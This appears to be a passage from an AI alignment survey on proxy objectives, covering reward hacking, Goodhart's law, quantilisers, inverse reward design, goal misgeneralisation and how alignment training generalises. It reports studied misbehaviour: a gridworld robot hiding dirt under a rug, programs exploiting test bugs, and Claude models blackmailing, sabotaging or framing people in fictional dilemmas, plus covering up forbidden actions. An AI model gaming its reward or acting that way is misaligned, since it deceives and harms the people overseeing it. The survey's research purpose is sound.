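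Suppose an optimiser splits 10 units of a resource between a and b, and the true value is √a + √b. An even split gives 2√5, about 4.47. If the proxy contains only a, the optimiser chooses a = 10 and b = 0, for a true value of √10, about 3.16. If it starts from a = 2 and b = 8, the true value rises from 4.24 to 4.47 and then falls, while the proxy rises throughout. Early success is therefore no evidence that further optimisation is safe.

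In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove a general version of this. In their model, people care about L features of the world, but the proxy includes fewer than L of them. More of any feature is better, but a resource constraint limits which combinations are possible. A robot keeps raising the proxy toward its highest possible value, or without end if there is none.

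The main theorem has two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing any feature far enough in either direction leads to a state that is impossible or worse than that level. This holds, for example, if utility and resource use are both sums over features, each unit increase in a feature takes at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resource falls towards zero. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility below any given level, whichever features the designers include in the proxy and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

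The square-root example meets the first condition but not the second, because b can't fall below zero and the true value can't fall below 3.16. If the true value were ln a + ln b instead, it would fall without limit as b approached zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no amount can be negative, the system produces about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

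The loss comes from competition for resources. If diversity and well-being didn't compete with revenue, leaving them out of the objective would do no harm. Designers can prevent the loss by making the robot keep every omitted feature at its starting level, since any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But if the robot starts from a = 2 and b = 8, this constraint would also prevent it from reaching the even split. It is also hard to make a robot preserve features that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can benefit if they update the proxy at regular intervals, for example by adding b once a has grown enough.

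### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much designers would have to specify to make a very capable agent safe. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. In their setup, the designers fix the objective in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximises the objective.

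Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines:

- **Contemporary value**, V₀, is the best average true reward that a policy can earn if nobody uses any information about the environment or the designers' preferences to choose it. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- **Primordial value**, V̄, is the best average true reward that results when a fully informed agent maximises a reward function chosen without any such information. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function might rearrange the whole world to suit it.

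Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†. The threshold can be anywhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second case. Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ and σ̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be much higher.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information I, in bits, that an objective must contain about the true reward if the agent is to reach the threshold:

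I ≥ (1/p) · D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments that the designers consider possible. D measures how far the threshold is above the result of optimising a random objective:

D(x, y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y))

To see where 1/p comes from, suppose p is one in a million and all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designers don't know which one, so the outcome the objective ranks highest within each group has to be good in enough of the groups. If information about one group reveals nothing about the others, the designers need an average of at least D bits per group, or at least a million times D bits in total.

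With a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.01 for V̄ + σ̄/2, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits, an amount that would fit in a 300-kilobyte file. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, so people supplying the information this way would have to make at least 2.3 million choices, which is expensive but possible.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures. In their example of a coding agent that runs an energy grid, describing one outcome takes terabytes, and a sufficient contingency plan lists "perhaps millions or billions" of outcomes. These figures are illustrative and don't follow from the theorem. D reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are so rare that finding one by chance is about as unlikely as guessing the contents of a terabyte-sized file.

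The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. But people's preferences are correlated, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. A second theorem allows for this by dividing outcomes into cells, with the same reward throughout each cell and independent rewards across cells. The bound then depends on the attainability of whole cells. Marklund and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

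The result depends heavily on that argument. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the chance that at least one is attainable is still one in a million. If their chances are independent, it is 63 per cent. If every cell is like this second case, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4. Real outcomes are probably somewhere in between, and the theorem doesn't determine where.

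How the agent breaks ties also matters. An objective that gives every outcome the same score contains no information. Given such an objective, the agent in the model chooses whichever achievable outcome comes first in a fixed list, even if this takes great effort, rather than doing nothing. If it instead fell back on the best uninformed policy, it would earn V₀ with zero bits and the theorem would fail, though such an agent would be safe but useless. The theorem is therefore about agents that look only at outcomes, and a preference for inaction would be a simple way around it.

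The bound also doesn't cover cases where designers keep correcting the objective, or where an agent stays uncertain about its reward and asks questions. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend research on these cases. They also note that most current systems stop learning before deployment and don't explicitly maximise an objective afterwards.

Limiting the agent's capability can make even a poor objective useful. Marklund and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies:

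maximise λ · (average proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

P is the agent's distribution over policies, P₀ chooses uniformly among the best uninformed policies, and the KL divergence measures how much P differs from P₀. A smaller λ keeps the agent closer to P₀. If there is some chance that a few of the policies in P₀ are better than others in the true environment, then for any positive number of bits, there are a proxy within that limit and a λ for which the agent earns more than V₀, because even a small hint about which harmless policy is better helps an agent that changes its behaviour only slightly. But the theorem shows only that a suitable λ exists, not how to find it or how large the gain would be.

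### Telling a catastrophe from a disappointment

Most of the theory measures a policy by its regret. This can't distinguish an agent that does some good, but less than it could, from one that leaves people worse off than before. In November 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, replaced their earlier baselines with two others. Baseline value, V∅, is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value, V⊥, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with people's preferences and has the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

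V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

An outcome is η-catastrophic if the agent has undone at least a fraction η of the difference between the baseline value (the value of the world as it would have been) and the orthogonal value (the value of a world unrelated to what people want). In one example, a state moves around a 48-by-48 grid, and people gradually push it towards a place they like. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase also brings the value below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the difference.

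For a more intuitive example, suppose a player has spent a long time building a city in the computer game Minecraft. A program that fills every cell of the world with a random block, or with air, destroys the city. A player with a phobia of spiders might consider a city of spider-shaped buildings even worse, but a short program is very unlikely to produce one by accident. Orthogonal value is therefore meant to represent the damage an indifferent agent does, and the worst possible value represents the damage a malicious agent would do.

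The newer definition no longer depends on how an agent would optimise a random reward, and it makes catastrophe a matter of degree. It gives no new bound on how likely a catastrophe is. It also averages over everything the designers are unsure about, so it can miss a small chance of ruin. In the grid example, a design that earns 9 in 99 per cent of cases and nothing in the rest averages 8.91. This is above the baseline, so the design isn't catastrophic to any positive degree under this definition.

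### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it. The damage depends on how large the measure's rare errors are. Suppose a company generates many programs and keeps the ones with the highest test scores. Each score is the program's true quality plus an error. If errors never exceed 5 points while true quality can reach hundreds, very high scores come almost entirely from true quality, and choosing higher scores keeps leading to better programs.

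Now suppose one program in a thousand exploits a bug in the test and scores above all the others. If the company picks at random from the top 10 per cent, one pick in a hundred exploits the bug. If it picks from the top 0.1 per cent, every pick does. The stricter selection is then useless if these programs are of average quality, and harmful if exploiting the bug makes them worse than average.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes mathematical results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka that make this more precise. The results compare how often extreme values occur in the true goal and in the error, which depends on the tails of their distributions. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, and in some cases the expected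 true value falls without limit. The proofs cover particular families of distributions.

Maier and colleagues argue that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for complex human preferences can be wrong in many ways, any of which may produce extreme errors. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, since nobody can work out in advance when it will start to do harm. They suggest stopping training early or restricting the size of the model.

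The claim about the default has been argued for but not proved. If we can't measure the error's tail, we don't know whether it is heavy or light. This also makes it hard to choose the limit, because developers can't tell whether they have stopped before the harm begins. Still, if the harm might be irreversible, uncertainty about where it begins is a good reason to leave a wide margin.

### Errors that do no harm, or even help

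An error in a proxy matters only if training leads the system towards it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. It makes outputs with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. In a simplified model where outputs don't share features, the score that determines an output's probability changes at the rate

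π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the current probability of output y, r(y) is its reward and V is the current average reward. Because of the factor π(y), training reinforces common outputs much faster than rare ones.

An accurate reward can take longer than an inaccurate one to train a model to produce the best output. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. They start with probabilities of 1, 20 and 79 per cent, so the average reward is −0.62. Each output's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That rate is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the best output and 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.28, for the mediocre one, which is more than 17 times as fast. The model soon produces the mediocre output nearly every time and takes a long time to move away from it. If an inaccurate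 reward gives the mediocre output −1 instead, that output's score no longer rises and training moves directly towards the best output.

Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. The proxy that avoids the delay is hackable because it ranks an output that is nearly always terrible but occasionally excellent above one that is reliably mediocre. After a realistic amount of training, an unhackable reward can therefore lead to a worse result than a hackable one.

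They also identify two kinds of error that usually do little harm. The first is a wrong reward that is still below the average at the start, because training generally makes that output less likely. The second is a wrong reward for an output that the model almost never produces. But the initial probability that the second guarantee allows shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter if training continues.

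The proofs assume a simple model with a single prompt and exact calculations of each update, but experiments with real language models gave some support. When Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to meet two constraints, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both schemes tended to work. They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each. A measure of reward model quality that ignored probably harmless errors usually predicted the training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4.

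### Proxies that work under ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the situations they have seen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this correlation to define reward hacking. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does.

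In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. When the researchers trained a policy on speed alone, the correlation broke down and the total commute was longer than under the base policy. The same thing happened in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in a language model trained on a learned reward.

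Their remedy is to penalise the new policy for visiting different states and actions from the base policy. Let μ(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends on action a in state s. The penalty depends on the chi-squared divergence

χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base

which becomes very large if the new policy spends much time where the base policy rarely goes. For example, raising the share of one situation from 1 to 50 per cent adds 0.49² ÷ 0.01, or about 24.

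We can see why this works by splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error that is uncorrelated with it under the base policy. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, a new policy can gain at most √χ² from a quantity with a standard deviation of 1. The error can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy's gain, and

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

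Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward could have fallen. With a higher correlation, the policy can move further from the base policy before the bound becomes negative.

Developers of language models already use a penalty of this kind, but it usually compares the probabilities of individual actions. A small change in actions can lead to very different states, as when a car takes one wrong turn onto a railway line. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising differences in the states visited led to higher true reward in all their test environments.

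The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of the correlation r. To estimate r, designers need true rewards for at least a sample of ordinary behaviour, which may require careful inspection. The guarantee also doesn't cover truly new solutions, because χ² is infinite for a policy that does anything the base policy never does.

### What weaker optimisation buys

Choosing at random among good options did well in the house with faulty reward sensors, and the same idea protects against other hidden harms. *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilisers using the example of an agent whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would take the most profitable action, whatever its side effects. A q-quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions,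 ranks them by the proxy, here profit, and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

Let P(a) be the ordinary probability of action a and Q(a) the quantiliser's. Since the quantiliser only discards actions and rescales the rest, Q(a) is at most P(a)/q. If the hidden cost c(a) is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(a) · c(a)

so the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the ordinary one. Nobody needs to know what the cost is. Any method that guarantees this for every possible cost must also keep each Q(a) below P(a)/q, and among such methods the quantiliser has the highest average proxy score.

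For example, suppose ordinary trading strategies earn between £0 and £100,000, with all profits equally likely. One in a million causes a crash that costs society £100 million, so a strategy chosen at random has an expected cost of £100. In the worst case, the strategies that cause crashes are also the most profitable. The table gives amounts in thousands of pounds.

| Fraction q | Average profit | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net value |
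|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary trading) | 50 | 0.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 | 94 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 10 | 89.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 100 | −0.05 |

A maximiser would earn £100,000, but might do so in a way that is certain to cause the crash. Mild selection provides most of the benefit, and stricter selection adds little profit while the possible cost keeps growing. In this example, the guaranteed net value is highest when q is about 0.045. To find that value of q, designers would need to know the ordinary expected cost, which is hard to estimate when disasters are this rare.

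The guarantee depends on ordinary behaviour being safe, and it can weaken when the agent acts repeatedly. If a disaster requires a particular action on each of five days, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 can make each action ten times as likely and the whole sequence 100,000 times as likely. Designers can avoid this by applying the quantiliser once to a complete five-day plan, but they then need a distribution of ordinary plans. A quantiliser also can't find a solution that people would never try.

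Another option is to limit specific kinds of cheating and otherwise let the system optimise freely. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a version of this with a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid with four units of dirt and a bin. The robot can take dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy counts cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts only units that reach the bin. A cost signal adds 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and 1 if it is still carrying a unit at the end.

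In this environment, the gain in the proxy over an episode is exactly

proxy = true reward + cost

Each unit the robot delivers adds 1 to both the proxy and the true reward. Each unit it covers, or picks up and never delivers, adds 1 to both the proxy and the cost. If the designers enforce a hard limit of K on the total cost, the true reward is at least the proxy minus K in every episode. For example, if the proxy has risen by 4 and K is 1, at least three units are in the bin.

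Osei subtracted a fixed penalty for each unit of cost and didn't test a hard limit. Osei also trained the robot on demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty achieved by itself. A robot trained only on the proxy covered two units and delivered none. The robot trained with the penalty and demonstrations covered none and delivered two of the four. Its recorded cost was 1, which means it was still carrying a third unit when the episode ended.

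The robot was trained and tested on only one layout. The equation holds because only a few things can happen to each unit of dirt, and the designer listed them all. If the robot could also push dirt behind a cupboard, the proxy would rise without any change in the true reward or the cost, and the guarantee would fail. A hard limit on cheating allows much stronger optimisation than a quantiliser does, but only if the designers know every way to cheat and can detect each one.

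## How should an objective extend to situations nobody foresaw?

No set of examples determines how an objective should extend to a new kind of situation. Designers have to add assumptions about which extensions are plausible, because otherwise every extension fits the examples. A system can then act where the plausible extensions agree, and hold back or ask a person where they differ. Designers then don't have to list every way to go wrong, which Osei had to do for the cleaning gridworld. But this works only if at least one of the extensions the system considers is roughly correct, and if the system can detect that the situation is new.

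### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose designers teach the office robot what litter is by labelling objects on the floor. In their examples, everything shorter than 5 centimetres, such as bottle caps and sweet wrappers, is litter, and everything longer is something people want to keep. The robot could learn to remove things that nobody wants, or to remove things shorter than 5 centimetres. Both rules give the right answer for every example. But if somebody drops a wedding ring, the robot would remove it only under the second rule.

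We can always construct such a pair by taking any rule that fits the examples and reversing its answer for one object that isn't among them. The new rule fits the examples just as well. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each object, which makes 1,024 kinds of object. If the designers label 1,000 kinds, a rule can still give either answer for each of the other 24, so 2²⁴ rules, or almost 17 million, fit every label. More labels help only if they cover new kinds, and a real office has far more than 1,024.

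Learning systems can still generalise to new situations because they favour some rules over others, usually simpler ones. This often works, but the simplest rule may not be the intended one. Taylor and colleagues retell an old story about a neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones very well. But all the pictures of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all the pictures of American tanks from cloudy days, and the network was sorting them by brightness.

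### Three causes of failure in a new case

If the robot throws the ring away, the objective itself may be wrong. A robot that gets a point for each short object it removes will throw away rings, however well it learns. Most proxy failures are of this kind, and fixing them requires a better objective.

The objective may also be right in the new case while the system has learned to pursue something else. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show this in *Goal Misgeneralization* with an agent in a simulated 3D world that gains reward for each coloured sphere it visits in the correct order and loses reward for each one it visits out of order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and kept losing reward, even though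 it could observe the losses.

The reward function was correct throughout this experiment. During training, following the bot and visiting the spheres in order produced the same behaviour, and the agent learned to follow the bot, which was the wrong rule. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new setting the system keeps the abilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal. They contrast it with a loss of ability, as when they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. The able agent with the wrong goal did worse than an agent that does nothing or moves at random, which usually earns a reward of 0 or 1.

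In other cases, the intention itself doesn't determine what to do. Stuart Armstrong's slides *"Generalised" models* give the example of someone in the 1980s who is Croatian, a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. As long as Yugoslavia exists, these commitments are compatible and can all be strong. After it breaks up, the person has to choose between them, and nothing in their earlier preferences settles the choice. An AI system acting for them in 1992 couldn't work out the answer even from a perfect record of what they wanted in 1985, so the person would have to make a new decision.

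### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers the case where the objective is wrong. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she leaves lava out of her reward function. A robot that takes this function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. The paper proposes that the robot should treat the function as evidence about what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it.

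In their model, a list of feature counts φ describes each route, such as how many cells of dirt, grass and lava it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights w, one per feature, and the reward for a route is w · φ, which is each count times its weight, added up. Let w be the true weights, v the weights that Alice writes and M the environment she has in mind. A robot that optimises v in M produces certain average feature counts, φᵥ. The likelihood that Alice writes v is

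P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β · w · φᵥ)

So she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour that is truly good in M. β measures how skilled she is at this. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward function:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φᵥ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of w. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w · φᵤ) over every reward function u that Alice could have written. Without dividing by Z(w), the robot would favour true rewards that give high scores to all behaviour, whatever Alice wrote.

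For example, suppose Alice's test map has a dirt route of six cells and a grass shortcut of three. Each dirt cell is worth −1, and the robot doesn't know whether a grass cell is worth −3 or −1. If it is −3, the dirt route scores −6 and the shortcut −9. If it is −1, they score −6 and −3. Alice's reward function sends the robot along the dirt. Suppose also that β is 1 and that the only other function she could have written would have sent the robot over the grass. The probability that she would write the function she did is then 95 per cent if grass is worth −3 and 5 per cent if it is worth −1. A robot that considered the two values equally likely is now 95 per cent sure that a grass cell is worth −3 to Alice.

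The robot learns nothing about lava in this way. No route on the test map crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero, both in the likelihood and in Z(w). Whatever number Alice wrote for lava, every possible true value remains as probable as before.

Suppose the robot is on a new map and can take either a short route, with three cells of dirt and one of lava, or a long route, with eight cells of dirt. It considers three values for lava equally likely.

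| True value of lava | Short route through lava | Long route on dirt |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −8 |
| 0 | −3 | −8 |
| +10 | 7 | −8 |
| Average | −3 | −8 |
| Worst case | −13 | −8 |

If the written objective gives lava a weight of 0, a robot that follows it literally takes the short route. So does a robot that maximises average reward over its beliefs about the weights, because it chooses as if the average weights were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long one.

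The result of planning for the worst case depends on which reference point scores zero. Suppose the robot scores both routes relative to the short one. The short route then scores 0 under every hypothesis, while the long route scores 5, −5 or −15. Since the long route's worst score is −15, the robot takes the short route and drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results with the average features of the training environment, which make familiar behaviour the default. They think this worked because their test maps were similar to the training map, so a familiar kind of route was usually available.

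In simulations, the robot avoided lava more reliably than one that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors agreed in training but disagreed afterwards. For some new cells, one sensor's readings matched the target and the other's matched grass. The robot couldn't tell from the evidence which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, so it cautiously went to a target that both sensors detected.

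### When the missing feature is invisible

The robot can be cautious about lava without a lava detector. In a harder version of the experiment, neither Alice nor the robot had a category for lava. The robot received 50 measurements of each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Lava cells produced unusual combinations of measurements. Reward functions that matched on dirt and grass differed on these combinations, so the robot still avoided the lava.

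But if the robot's description leaves out whatever distinguishes lava from dirt, every possible reward function must assign the two the same reward. Planning for the worst case then gives the robot no reason to go around the lava.

A poor description can also make all the hypotheses wrong in the same direction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that describes terrain by its red, green and blue values. Suppose, for illustration, that grass is pure green, lava is pure red, and targets are yellow, which is red plus green. If the reward is a weighted sum of the three colours, the reward for a target must equal the reward for lava plus the reward for grass. If a target is worth 1 and grass is worth −0.2, lava must be worth 1.2. Any such function that rewards targets and penalises grass therefore rewards lava even more than targets, and a robot that considers only these functions will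 be sure that lava is good.

More flexible reward functions would avoid this problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops the requirement that the reward be a weighted sum and assumes only that the robot has prior probabilities for the possible true rewards and can approximately update them. But those possibilities still have to include a reward function close to the true one. The robot also has to know which environment the designer had in mind, which is easy for one test map but much harder for a language model trained on thousands of tasks.

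Even when everything works, the robot avoids whatever is unfamiliar. If the new cell had contained a pot of gold instead of lava, the robot would still have taken the long way round, because gold would have been unfamiliar too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Asking, staying typical and extrapolating

A system can decide when to ask for help by keeping every rule that fits the examples so far and acting only when those rules all agree. Taylor and colleagues discuss a version of this called KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". In the tank story, a KWIK learner might consider one rule based on tank type and another based on brightness. The rules would disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so the learner would ask a person for the label. Likewise, an office robot that had kept both rules about litter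 would ask about the ring.

If one of the rules is correct and people answer accurately, such a learner never makes a mistake, because it acts only when all the remaining rules, including the correct one, agree. Each answer also eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with 100 rules asks at most 99 questions. Choosing the rules is difficult. If the correct one is missing, the others may all agree on a wrong answer, and the learner won't ask. Listing every possible rule would avoid this, but some rules would then disagree about each new case, so the learner would have to ask every time. Taylor and colleagues reported in 2016 that efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of rules.

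Modern systems can measure disagreement in other ways, but they rely on a similar assumption. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) trains several value estimates in parallel and gives less weight to a reward if the estimates disagree or if the people rating it do. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in simulated tasks with simulated raters. The method assumes that a reward can be far wrong only where measured disagreement is high, but disagreement among raters can't reveal a mistake they all make, such as taking the smell of bleach to mean that a floor is clean.

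Another approach is to give the system a conservative concept, which covers typical examples and excludes strange ones. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that makes screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, tiny, useless screwdrivers may also qualify and be cheaper to make. If it accepts only exact copies of its examples, it can't make any new ones. The designers want something in between, but Taylor and colleagues aren't sure that "conservative" describes a single well-defined kind of concept.

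Ordinary training doesn't produce such concepts, because a system that searches for the highest score tends to find the classifier's rare errors. Adding some of these strange objects to the training data helps with those objects, but the system can usually find others.

A conservative system needs a good measure of how typical something is, though it doesn't need a list of rival rules. A robot that records only the length of each object can't tell that a gold ring is unusual, because a ring is a typical length for litter, but a robot that records material can tell that the ring is unlike the plastic caps and paper wrappers in its examples. A measure can also be too strict. If the screwdriver system doesn't have the exact paints used on its examples, it may reject everything it can make.

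Both approaches tell the system when to stop, so a system that often met new situations would often stop. Concept extrapolation is meant to let the system continue. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define it as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. They call the underlying problem model splintering, in which the features or concepts a system relies on shift as the world changes. For the office robot, short objects used to be unwanted, but the ring is both short and wanted.

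According to the introduction to *concept extrapolation key posts*, extending concepts to new situations is unavoidable because training data is always insufficient. People can do this to some extent, and an aligned AI would have to be better at it. Physicists have often succeeded. For example, Armstrong's slides list a series of gas models, from the ideal gas law to models of bouncing atoms. The concept of temperature carried over to the later models as a measure of how energetically the atoms move.

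When features that used to occur together no longer do, a system that extrapolates must notice this and have a reason to keep one and drop another. Physicists could test whether their new concept of temperature predicted thermometer readings, but no instrument shows whether a new concept of litter is right. The robot would need to know why people remove litter, or have a person who can tell it which feature mattered, much as the assistant in an assistance game learns from its user. A change in the system's whole ontology is harder still, because the old features may have no counterpart in the new description. Where the intention doesn't settle a case, several extensions may be equally faithful to it, and the best a system can do is recognise this and leave the decision to people.

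### What carries over in trained language models

Developers of language models mostly rely on good behaviour learned in training to carry over to new situations, and recent experiments have measured how far it does. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22 per cent of cases on average.

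The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant had refused the unethical option. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the assistant's responses also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1 per cent with almost three times as much data.

They then tried training on conversations that looked very different from the test. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. This data worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas while using one twenty-eighth as much text. It also produced better results on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour, where training on the test-like dilemmas hadn't reduced misbehaviour.

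Another experiment trained a model on stories about AI systems that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. Few of the stories resembled the test, but training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In related experiments, improvements from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that reasons and principles generalise better than examples of correct behaviour. This makes sense in the ring example, where many rules fit the robot's labels but fewer also fit an explanation of why people want litter removed. The advice data's success depended heavily on the quality of its answers, not just on its being indirect. In the final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the rate was 19 per cent, only slightly below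 where it started. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

More varied training also rules out some unintended goals. Shah and colleagues saw this in a simple game where an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters are nearly always around, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step games had played both with and without monsters, and they switched to apples. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect when they added descriptions of unused software tools to ordinary safety conversations. The model then improved faster on the dilemmas, in which it did use tools.

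Developers can also tell the model how its feedback is flawed. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of the evaluator. After training, they tell the model that its evaluator is better than any used in training. As in inverse reward design, the model interprets the reward based on how it was produced.

In one experiment, a user proposes an answer to a simple addition problem, and a small language model judges whether it is correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earns 1 point, while accepting it earns between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how much the evaluator likes agreement. A label tells the model how much the evaluator likes agreement. After training, the researchers gave the model a label for an evaluator who gives no credit for false agreement. It accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per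 cent for a model trained without labels. Results varied widely across nine runs, with a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points. Six runs worked well, but in the other three the model kept its habit of agreeing.

The new label of zero continued a pattern the model had already seen, because it did better in training by telling the truth whenever false agreement earned less than 1 point. The second experiment was harder, because all the training articles were politically slanted and the researchers then asked for unbiased ones. Correct labels raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8 to 64.8 per cent. The model scored 82.0 per cent before any of this training, although it also refused more often. The labels therefore undid part of the damage from the biased data, but developers would have done better on this measure by not training on that data.

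*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more grounds for optimism. AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked in longer conversations, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for. But each method targeted a problem that researchers had already identified and could measure, so the tests show that a fix can carry over to new instances of a known failure.

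Experience with deployed models has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), who leads research on the inner workings of models at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He lists recent misbehaviour by Claude and other models, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing in the fictional dilemmas. Models can evidently do almost perfectly on those dilemmas and still misbehave seriously elsewhere.

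## Can an objective refer to the world itself instead of to sensor readings?

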